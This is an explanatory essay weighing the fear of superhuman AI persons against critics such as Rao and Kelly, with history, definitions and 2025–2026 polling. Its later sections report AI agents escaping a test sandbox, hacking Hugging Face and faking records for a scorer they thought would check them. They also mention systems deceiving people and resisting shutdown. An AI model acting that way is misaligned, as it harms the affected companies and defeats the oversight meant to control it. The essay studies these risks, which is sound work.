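# The fear of creating artificial people smarter than humans: the objections to it and the case that advanced AI is dangerous

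## The fear and the words it is stated in

The fear of an artificial person smarter than humans is that engineers will build a machine that has a self, experiences and wishes of its own, that is more intelligent than any human, and that will turn against us. The story began on the stage about a century ago. Computer scientists took up parts of it in the 1950s, and it has moved into politics and opinion polling since 2022, when ChatGPT made conversation with a machine an everyday experience. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that requires intelligence when people do it, such as translating, programming or planning.

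Two different camps reject this picture. Critics of the fear, including philosophers and roboticists, hold that "an artificial person smarter than us" has no clear meaning, or that people who fear one misunderstand what intelligence is and does. Many researchers who think advanced AI could be dangerous, perhaps enough to cause human extinction, don't rely on the idea of an artificial person either. They argue from what a very capable system might do, and it matters little to them whether the system is conscious. The camps often talk past each other, because rebutting the film version doesn't answer the researchers' argument.

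It helps to take the story apart. It makes four claims about the machine:

1. It would be someone. It would have a self and experiences, and things would matter to it.
2. It would be more intelligent than any human.
3. It would want things that it could get only at our expense.
4. Its intelligence would give it the power to get them.

A person can accept some of these claims and deny the rest. A proof that no machine can have experiences would rule out the idea that the machine is someone, but a program could still empty bank accounts. And since very few people are a threat to humanity, showing that a machine is someone would not by itself show that it is dangerous.

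### A century of the story

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are artificial people made of living tissue, and a factory sells them as workers. At first they feel nothing. A visitor, Helena, persuades the factory's physiologist to make some of them more like humans. These altered robots lead a revolt, and the robots kill every human except one. Čapek's robots have excellent memories but never think of anything new. They win because they are numerous and governments have armed them. So in the oldest version of the fear, the machines are persons who want what humans have, but they are not smarter than humans.

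The idea that artificial people might be smarter than humans came from computer scientists. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing, a founder of the field, asked where we would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than we do. Even if we could keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes the passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* and names Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good among the other pioneers who raised concerns.

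Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote the most influential page of this early literature in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good does not give the machine a resentful self anywhere in this argument, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it soon.

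Three years later, the machine had a self again in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), for which Stanley Kubrick took Good on as an adviser. In the film, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft. When two astronauts agree to disconnect HAL, it kills one of them and three hibernating crew members. As the survivor takes its memory apart, it pleads with him and tells him that it is afraid. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In both films, the machine's power comes from the job it was given. HAL operates the airlocks and Skynet controls the missiles, so even a rather stupid machine in either position could have killed many people.

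In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Good's line of thought at length. According to Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the book gave authority to an idea that many people had considered science fiction. Bostrom asked in a chapter title whether doom was the default outcome. The machines he described have no personality, and the best-known is tasked with making as many paper clips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He stated in the preface that he was not claiming any big breakthrough was near.

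Later warnings were shorter and came from more prominent people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction, which is partly why so many people could sign it. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organised, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble listed economic obsolescence, loss of freedom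 and control, and dangers to national security alongside extinction.

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the concern that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) described an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of slower development and a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence. None of these public warnings depended on the claim that the machine would be a person, as the films did, though the films are what many readers first think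 of when they hear "AI".

### The gorilla argument

At its strongest the story needs no robot with a grudge. A gorilla is far stronger than a person. All the same, what becomes of gorillas depends on human decisions about logging, mining, farming and hunting. Both species are critically endangered. The mountain gorillas of central Africa have grown in number in recent decades, and they owe it to people who chose to guard them. Bostrom drew the parallel with our own future in the preface to *Superintelligence*, and Russell gave it a name, the "gorilla problem", in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

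- Humans decide what becomes of gorillas because humans are the more intelligent species.
- Engineers are trying to build machines that are more intelligent than humans, and they may succeed.
- Such machines would stand to us as we stand to gorillas.
- So the machines would decide what becomes of us, and we would depend on their goodwill, or on whatever they had in its place.

The conclusion is that humans would depend on the machines. It leaves open whether they would treat us well, and its force comes from the thought that no sane species would volunteer to find out. The argument doesn't assume that the machines would hate us. Hardly anyone who clears a forest for a farm or a mine bears gorillas any ill will. Russell writes of chimpanzees and other species "that survive only because we deign to allow it", and the physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point in 2015 with the example of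 engineers who flood an anthill when they build a dam and may not even notice that it was there.

The gorilla argument does not rely on all four claims in full. It does not depend on the machine being someone, and on conflict with us it requires only the modest assumption that whatever the machine does will use up or disturb things we need. It rests on the other two claims, that "more intelligent than humans" describes something engineers could build and that such intelligence brings power. A reader who doubts that humans owe their position to intelligence, rather than to language, numbers or accumulated culture, will not accept its opening premise.

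The comparison with gorillas also has a weakness. Gorillas had no say in how humans turned out, whereas engineers choose what a machine learns from and test it before they release it. People who accept the argument answer that this influence helps only as far as the designers know how to use it, and that nobody has yet shown how to give a machine reliable goodwill.

One way of stating the argument brings the artificial person back in. *The Economist*, reviewing Bostrom's book, spoke of introducing "a second intelligent species onto Earth". The word "species" implies offspring and a history of competing to survive, which a computer program might not have. A reader who accepts the word has therefore accepted a good part of the film as well.

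### Six terms

Several other words in this dispute have everyday meanings with a person built into them, so it is worth fixing them now.

Bostrom, as quoted in Undark, defines *superintelligence* as an intellect whose cognitive performance goes far beyond that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". He added that the definition leaves open how the system works inside and whether it has conscious experience, so a superintelligence could be an artificial person or could have no inner life at all. Because the definition covers virtually all domains, a system that beats every human at mathematics and programming but cannot run a negotiation or a warehouse is not a superintelligence.

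*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a lower bar. It means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while other definitions don't mention autonomy or economic value. So two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree on every fact about the system they are discussing.

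In the technical sense, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a result, whether or not it experiences anything. The AI agents that companies now sell fit this description. A user sets a task, and the system writes code, runs it, reads the error message, changes the code and repeats this until it finishes or gets stuck. Philosophers often use "agent" for a being that acts for reasons and is responsible for what it does, which is close to "person", but a program can be an agent in the technical sense without being a person.

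*Consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be a given creature or system. Presumably a bat is conscious and a brick is not. The term covers feeling, seeing and being in pain, but not being clever.

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits to something because of a likeness that does not establish them. A chatbot that produces the sentence "I am afraid" has learned from a huge amount of human writing that contains such sentences, so the sentence alone is poor evidence of fear. Whether the system has anything like fear remains an open question, but inferring fear from the sentence alone would be a mistake even if the conclusion were true.

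*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment alone would not make AI safe, because those people may intend something terrible. For example, a system that faithfully helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is aligned with the criminal.

A chess program shows how separate these properties can be. Stockfish, which is free, plays better than any human who has ever lived, so its performance is superhuman, but only in one narrow field. It looks ahead through enormous numbers of possible continuations, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force.

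Whether the chess program Stockfish is an agent depends on how someone uses it. If they give it a single position and ask for a score, it returns a number and doesn't choose actions over many steps. If they connect it to an online account and let it play a whole game, it is an agent, because it can give up a pawn now for an attack ten moves later and respond to each attempt to stop that attack. Its chess knowledge is the same in both cases. People watching the game will say that it "wants" the open file, which helps them predict its next move whether or not the program feels anything.

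People don't judge consciousness by skill at chess. Almost nobody thinks the chess program Stockfish is conscious, and no one would change their mind because the next version gained fifty rating points. A six-year-old who loses her queen on move five is conscious, and she may be bored, thrilled or furious as she plays.

The example shows only that performance, agency and consciousness need not occur together in a small, tidy domain. Someone could still argue that a system able to do everything a human can do would have to be an agent, or even conscious. That claim needs a separate argument, because the fact that humans have all three does not show that such a system must.

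### What the polls can and cannot show

Surveys clearly show that many people worry about AI. They provide much less evidence on whether people are worried about an artificial person, mostly because of the questions people were asked.

Answers in respondents' own words are the best place to see how people state the fear. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 US adults to rate the risks and benefits of AI for society and then give the main reason for their answer (Pew Research Center, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57% rated the risks as high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. Among the 57%, the most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy (27%). Others cited damage to accurate information (18%), concerns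 about people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime or other misuse (11%). Another 9% cited job loss, according to New Space Economy (2025).

Respondents who had a machine with a will of its own in mind would most likely fall under Pew's "control" heading, which covers 17% of 57%, or about one adult in ten. That figure probably overstates their number, since the man Pew quotes under this heading wrote that society will be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about regulation rather than about a machine that rebels. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a similarly ambiguous result from an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI to stay under human control. People can want that because machines might rebel, or because a company might let machines approve mortgages with nobody checking.

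When pollsters supply the list of harms, ordinary social and economic ones rank highest. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Chapman University asks Americans every year what frightens them. In the 2026 edition, covered in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt officials came first, as they do every year. All such figures need caution, since 71% expect fewer jobs but only the 9% of worried respondents mentioned earlier named job loss as their main reason. People will agree that a harm is likely when a pollster names it, even though it may not be what bothers them most.

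That warning applies more strongly to extinction. Four polls from 2026 asked about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,202 respondents, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the figures from a second poll, by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos. The Blaze reported a third, by Politico and the research firm Public First. The magazine *The Argument* commissioned the fourth, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

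| Source and date of poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | US adults on Ipsos's standing panel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk 33% |
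| The Blaze, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |

Quinnipiac's 73% made the headlines, but it is the least informative number in the table, because a person can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about a 1% chance of extinction. When polls asked about the size of the risk, between 27% and 37% of people chose one of the higher answers, counting Politico's "almost certain" and "significant" together. That is still a remarkable share of a country. But only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues, and exactly 25% of the sample thought extinction likely but did not rank the technology as important. Either they do not hold the belief firmly or they see nothing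 that voting could do about it.

All four questions specify an outcome but not its cause. Humanity could end because a machine pursued its own goals, a government gave software control of its weapons, or someone used AI to design a virus. A respondent who had any of these in mind would tick the same box.

Quinnipiac did ask one question that separates some of them. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity." This forced choice hides how many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published in September, asked about the two worries separately. Most respondents feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use it to harm others. Quinnipiac's 33% may also include people who don't believe in artificial persons,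 because after a summer of news about escaped AI agents, a respondent could choose that answer while thinking of the systems as software that had gone badly wrong.

The most detailed survey questions about superhuman machines come from the Future of Life Institute, an interested party. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the institute's survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just before it released the Superintelligence Statement. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. The description attributes no feelings or selfhood to the machine, but it does include the ability to outmanoeuvre human organisations. Respondents also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman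 systems could take months or even weeks. They then judged whether each of six risks was a good reason not to build such systems. 66% said this of the possibility that the systems would become impossible to control, and 66% of human extinction. The figure was 65% for both the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology and the replacement of human decision-making. All six figures fell between 61% and 66%, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The similar figures could mean that Americans fear rebellious machines and powerful companies equally, or that respondents were expressing the same general unease in all six answers.

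The institute also tested what people knew about present-day AI. Many recognised that it cannot experience genuine emotions, which suggests that they do not take today's chatbots for persons. High scorers were also more worried, with 79% counting extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This may not mean that knowledge produces concern, because the test counts it as correct to say that present systems can deceive humans and act to prevent their own shutdown. The score therefore partly measures whether a respondent already shares the institute's view of AI. In the Chapman survey, by contrast, people who use AI a lot worry about it less, though Marketplace's reporter could not tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or enthusiasts use it more.

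One recent survey question comes close to asking about artificial people. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Some may have been thinking of machines with minds, and others of fake videos or chatbots that pass for customer service staff. To find out whether people fear a machine more if it has a mind, a pollster would have to describe the same superhuman system twice, once with experiences and wishes of its own and once without, and see whether the second version frightened people less.

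## The objection that an artificial person is not a clear idea

In his 2022 essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao argues that the phrase "an artificial person smarter than us" doesn't name a definite thing, and he puts the fear of such a machine on a level with the fear of ghosts. Someone who is afraid that a bridge will collapse can say what would have to happen, and an engineer can work out how likely it is. Someone who is afraid of ghosts cannot say how a ghost passes through a wall and still knocks a vase off a shelf, so the engineer cannot estimate the likelihood. Rao thinks that people who talk about the danger from an artificial person have not yet said anything clear enough to be true or false, which is a different objection from saying that the danger is small.

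### How Rao takes the fear apart

Rao starts with the words "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality" (roughly, having aims), "self-awareness" and "general intelligence", which all describe things that people notice in themselves. He thinks nobody understands those things well enough to apply the words to a machine, and he calls them pseudo-traits. He allows that there is something behind them, and compares them to "dark matter", a name for something that physicists have good reason to believe in but don't yet understand. He also allows that a careful philosopher can make progress by using the words in a narrower sense, as Ned Block does with consciousness. He objects to the loose sense, which he thinks accounts for about 90% of popular talk about AI.

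For these words to mean anything, in his view, they have to be about someone. Rao accordingly sets two conditions for a meaningful fear of AI as a special threat, different in kind from other technology:

- There is something it is like to be the machine.
- The machine's experience gives it a better grip on reality than ours gives us, in at least one respect, such as intelligence.

He complains that nearly everyone argues about the second condition and skips the first. Instead, he says, people take one measurable part of a trait and extrapolate from it. A person can think two moves ahead in a board game, and that is part of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, looks much further ahead. From this, he says, people conclude that superintelligence must be real and that the program is an early example of it.

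Rao answers that a printed bus timetable arguably "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead before its pattern repeats, so by this measure it is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. He adds that Go is a misleading place to start because the board is the whole game. A program can record a Go position completely, but any description of a city or a war leaves out almost everything.

He spells out the whole train of thought in eight steps, and supposes that sincere people go through them without noticing. Slightly condensed, they run as follows:

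1. People take a word such as "intelligence", which needs someone to have it, and forget about the someone.
2. They find a number that goes with the word, such as moves seen ahead or the size of a model, and extend its trend.
3. They treat twice the number as twice the intelligence.
4. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, are growing at the same pace.
5. They put a someone back in by giving the whole bundle a name, such as "AGI" or "superintelligence".
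6. They work out how this someone would behave, and conclude that it is a unique threat that calls for a special remedy, alignment.

None of this depends on the view that machines cannot have experiences. Rao doubts that computation is enough for experience, but he grants it for the sake of argument and explores the consequences with a thought experiment. Suppose someone replaces the neurons in a living salamander's brain, a few at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon and the result is robot A. Engineers also build robot B, which has the same kind of silicon brain from the start and behaves much as A does. Perhaps the salamander gradually died, and neither robot has experiences. Perhaps A has experiences because it grew out of an animal that had them, while B has none. Or perhaps both have them. Rao finds none of these answers obviously right.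 He can think of no good reason why experience must appear or disappear along the way, or why it can't, so he leaves open that a silicon brain could have it.

He chose a salamander because salamanders are not clever. If robot A has experiences, they have little to do with how intelligent it is.

Rao then asks whether there is anything it is like to be one of the AI systems that companies were actually building. The best known in 2022 were GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text, and DALL-E 2, which turned descriptions into pictures. He thinks there is nothing it is like to be either, because of what they learned from. A baby begins in what the psychologist William James called a "blooming, buzzing confusion" and gradually sorts it into a self and a world. She can do this because the confusion comes from a world. When she turns her head, the view shifts in a regular way, and a toy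 that rolls under a chair is still there afterwards.

Rao argues that the contents of the internet have no such order. They are a junk-heap of things people wrote and photographed, and they are not about anything in the way that the baby's field of view is about the room. A system that learns from the heap might at best have something like a dream, with time but no distance or bodies. Talking about a superintelligent GPT is then like talking about the "superintelligent shade of the color blue" in Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide*.

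Rao concedes that killer drones could be deadlier than guns, that a bad software update could cause pile-ups across a whole fleet of cars, and that trading programs could lose billions. He counts these as ordinary engineering risks, along with nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. So a reader could agree with his entire essay and still think that AI might kill everyone, as long as it did so the way a bomb or a chemical leak does.

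Rao also describes how the fear could become meaningful. A robot has a location, a boundary between itself and everything else, and a body that it might act to protect. Damage to that body can register in its brain. If engineers gave such a machine a huge amount of orderly sensory experience, it might form a self. They could then increase its abilities, and aligning it might become a real problem of its own. Rao allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, because it learned by playing against itself in a small but orderly world. He thinks the dangerous robot is about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real.

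### Byrnes's three questions

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, supposed that a machine does need a body before it can understand what is going on, make plans, change them when they fail and invent new technology. He asked whether Rao then thinks that nobody will ever build a robot with these abilities, that it would definitely not want to crush humanity, or that it definitely couldn't. Another reader copied his questions into the comments under Rao's essay.

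Byrnes rejected all three. He argued that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved alignment, and that engineers will eventually be able to run something like a brilliant human mind at high speed and in many copies. His questions are hard to avoid because they don't depend on the argument about internet text. Even if GPT-3 was a dead end, that wouldn't show that other AI systems will be. Companies already build robots, and if AI turned out to need a body, they would have good reason to give it one.

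Rao mostly answered that the machine couldn't. He agreed that forever is a long time, but still thought the route to such a machine massively unlikely. A machine that learned in a real world, however, would in his view remain within the reach of normal risk management, and dealing with it would be like "aligning" with sharks or with the virus that causes Covid-19. He argued that a hundred times more computing power would not make it a hundred times more effective, because the difficulty lies in the world rather than in the computing. He suspected that the benefits of more computing level off and that humans are already close to that level, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

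That may be right, but it is a different objection from the one in the essay. The claim that extra intelligence soon stops helping is clear, and evidence could count for or against it. It makes sense only if "a more effective agent than a human" makes sense, so Rao accepts that idea when he argues about where the benefits of intelligence level off. The virus is also a poor reason for reassurance, because it killed millions of people.

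Another reader raised the case of an AI system that spreads through security holes and encrypts the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao thought this was no different in kind from reactor meltdowns or toxic leaks. The reader replied that humanity survives a meltdown and people then change the design or close the plants, while some AI failures might leave nobody able to do either. So their disagreement about whether AI risk is "special" was really about whether engineers would get a second try. If they would not, that would be alarming even if the machine were not a person.

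### Danger without anyone inside

Other readers objected more simply that the essay did not describe their own worry, which does not involve consciousness. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, an essay from the same circle of researchers and amateurs, gives a fairly typical list of the human properties that would make AGI dangerous. The list includes situational awareness, strong goal-directedness, competence, unpredictability and deceptiveness, but not conscious experience.

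Rao could object that this list is itself full of pseudo-traits, since "awareness" and "deceptiveness" do sound like things that only a person could have. But we can define both without assuming that the program is a person. A program has situational awareness, in the relevant sense, if it uses information about its own circumstances, for example by behaving differently when its input suggests that someone is testing it. It is deceptive if it produces false statements because they get people to do what serves its goal. A security engineer can look for both without an opinion about what the program feels.

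Rao is right that the number of moves seen ahead is a poor measure of intelligence. But if the council closes a road, the bus timetable still lists a bus that no longer comes, while a route planner updated with the closure finds another way. They differ in how well each still reaches the result when circumstances change. People judged AlphaGo Zero in the same way. It played 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it won all of them. Whether abilities like these, which the timetable lacks, add up to a single scale of intelligence is a separate dispute.

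Even a process that cannot plan can be dangerous. Evolution has no self and no foresight. Variants that leave more copies become more common, and occasionally this produces a virus that brings much of human life to a halt. A virus is unlikely to kill everyone, because it needs living hosts to spread, but that limit comes from what evolution happens to select for, not from goodwill.

One of Rao's critics extends this to machines. In the critic's example, a computer searches through an immense number of designs for industrial robots. It simulates what would happen in the world if people had each design, and keeps the one whose effects come closest to some target. A design that people refuse to build has hardly any effects, so the search will tend to favour designs that persuade people to build them, even though nobody asked for persuasive designs and nothing in the computer wants to persuade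 anyone.

A search on that scale would take far more computing power than anyone will ever have, so the example is no reason to expect such a machine. Real programs have to narrow the search by trying promising options first. The critic proposes calling skill at narrowing the search "intelligence", a definition that doesn't involve experience. Under this definition, Rao can still call the resulting hazard ordinary, as he does with the virus, but he can no longer call it meaningless.

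Much of Rao's argument depends on a weak step, the claim that intelligence has to belong to someone. He reasons that if GPT-3 is no one, it can't be intelligent, so it can't become superintelligent and there is nothing special to fear. He illustrates the claim with the colour blue but never really argues for it, and the illustration is unfair because a program can do things and a colour can't. If a system can act competently without experience, then a machine doesn't need experience to be dangerous. But it would still need experience to be a person, so Rao's objection does count against the film version of the fear.

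### The claim about internet text, four years later

Rao's view amounted to a prediction that text-trained models could not support any "super" kind of agency, and that if they became dangerous, it would be in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is dangerous. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 gave a chance to check this prediction. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, explains that the agents found a previously unknown vulnerability, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosted data related to the test of hacking skills they were taking.

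Rao discussed the incident that August in a post he wrote with AI assistance. He concluded that planning autonomy "clearly occurred", but he did not think anyone had demonstrated goal autonomy, meaning that the agents had invented an ultimate aim of their own. He has not come to share the fear of AI either, and in October 2026 he compared "AI panic" to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism. But a system that plans its way through an unknown flaw in someone's software is very different from a stranger with a brick, so if the prediction was about what GPT-3's successors would be able to do, it was wrong.

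In his old essay, Rao expected that such systems might form "fantastical models of reality", and the agents of 2026 did. They inferred from a research paper that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, and many went to great lengths to fake a clean record for it. The real scorer made no such check. Rao compares them to the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), which runs a solar power station perfectly while believing that it serves a god. Rao was right that a machine might badly misread its situation, but he had also assumed that this would keep it from being very capable.

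The incident is an imperfect test, though, because the agents had learned from more than internet text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that the key to the incident is that it happened while OpenAI was training a new model, with a reward signal to judge how well it was doing. In such training, a system attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The system types a command, gets an error message and has to try something else. Rao could fairly say that this gives it a small world, as the Go board did for AlphaGo Zero, and that his claim was only about text. His claim could then stand, but it would no longer be reassuring. AI companies would already have made some progress, without building a robot, on an approach that he thought was about as likely to lead anywhere as a search for ghosts.

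A computer network is also an easy environment for a language model, since most of what happens there is reported as text. Running experiments is harder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes SciResearch-Eval, a test of how well AI systems use scientific judgement when experimenting on their own. Only a couple of the most powerful models could deal with unexpected faults in their equipment, which suggests that most systems, though no longer all, still cope badly with surprises.

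Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* draws the opposite conclusion to Rao's from the same technology. It says AI became general as soon as engineers began to pretrain large language models and use them interactively. Its example also comes from Douglas Adams, who wrote about neurotic lifts that sulk in basements. These were a joke in 1980, but a few hobbyists could now build one in two days with a language model and a cheap computer. The lift could talk about nearly anything, and nobody would have to believe that it was really sulking.

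Nobody has settled whether any of these systems has experiences. In October 2026 the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block, whose work on consciousness Rao had praised, argued in *Nature* that current AI is not conscious and is unlikely to become so on its present path. Bownds (2026) explains in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that they were responding to claims by Richard Dawkins and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, and to a preprint in which Anthropic reported computational signatures of a form of consciousness in its Claude model.

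Whether these systems are conscious matters a great deal for the systems themselves, because a conscious system might suffer, but it matters much less for the danger to us. The break-in at Hugging Face happened either way. If Block and his colleagues are right, a system can plan a break-in without having any experience. If they are wrong, these systems may already have experiences, and Rao's first condition no longer counts against the fear.

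### What is left of the criticism

Rao's attack works much better against the way people talk about AI. People very often infer sentience from rising ability, and then imagine someone with plans for us. This reasoning is as bad as he says. After the Hugging Face incident, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the rise and fall of agent civilisations and compared one agent to Philip of Macedon. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" can introduce unstated assumptions about sentience. She argues that in this case the talk of a civilisation and a conspiracy distracted people from OpenAI's own failures.

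People in the industry also write this way. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and warns that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is sure to lose. The claim that these systems are hard to predict is reasonable, but it doesn't need the word "creature", which implies appetites and a life to defend. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms for human traits are also widespread in work on language models, and becoming more so. They describe the tendency as automatic and unconscious, even in people with advanced technical expertise.

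Eric Drexler, who has long worked on the risks of advanced technology, thinks the mistake is more than a poor choice of words. He accuses AI safety researchers of "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that each had a single body and point of view and had to survive in order to reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry, so any likeness to animals has to be established case by case. Drexler's criticism is narrower than Rao's and more useful. He accepts that the idea of an animal-like machine makes sense, but says researchers have mistaken this one possible kind of AI for the only kind.

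By 2026 Rao himself had come to think that "anthropomorphism" was not enough of a criticism. When one agent found messages from others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". This doesn't prove that the agent was excited, just as a chatbot's "I am afraid" doesn't prove that it feels fear. But Rao thinks the words still mattered, because what an agent writes becomes part of what it, and any other agent that reads it, acts on next. He proposes an experiment in which researchers change what an agent has written and keep everything else as similar as they can. If the agent then acts differently, the words were influencing its behavior.

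The same approach helps with ordinary descriptions. "The agent wanted the answers" is harmless if it means that the agent tried one route after another until it got them, which anyone with the logs can check. Patel also wrote that the agents were "giddy with excitement", but nobody has said what they would have done differently if they had felt nothing, so that description can't yet be checked in the same way.

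## The objection that intelligence is not one scale

Even if a machine can be intelligent without experiencing anything, it may make no sense to call it smarter than a human. Several critics argue that "intelligence" covers many separate abilities, which nobody can add up into one total any more than they can add up a person's height, patience and singing voice. If these critics are right, Good's ultraintelligent machine and the gorilla argument both depend on a comparison that nobody can make.

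### Kelly's squirrel

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, calls superhuman AI a myth. He complains that technical people imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a mouse at the bottom, a genius near the top and room for a machine above that. He asks his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a horse, a parrot and a squirrel. Nobody can, because zoologists have many measures for many kinds of thinking and none that covers them all. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though humans are much better than squirrels at most other things.

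Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence is left over from the ladder of evolution, on which fish led up to reptiles, then mammals, then us. Biologists gave up that ladder because every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors. He expects AI to branch into many kinds, as species did. Engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has, and he thinks they will likewise invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature. Some of these will solve problems we can't, and he says we will want to call them "smarter" when they are just different.

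He also argues from engineering that a design that does everything has to make compromises, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones at each of their specialities. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine yet beats an average person at every physical task.

A specialized system can outperform a general one at its own task, but the relevant comparison is between general AI and humans. A general AI system could be worse at chess than Stockfish and still beat every human, and if it needed to play better, it could run Stockfish. A machine also doesn't need every human ability to displace people. The power loom put handloom weavers out of work even though all it could do was weave.

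Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make a more careful case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They reject the common assumption that AI moves along a line from narrow systems, through human-level ones, to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. But there are a great many goals and environments, and there is no correct way to list or weigh them. Someone could choose a list and weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but a colleague could choose another list, just as reasonable, and get a very different number.

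Critics also object to using humans as the reference point on the scale. People regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided it didn't count for much. Humans are also an odd standard. We learn to speak with little effort, but most of us are poor at abstract logic, and we can keep only a few things in mind at once.

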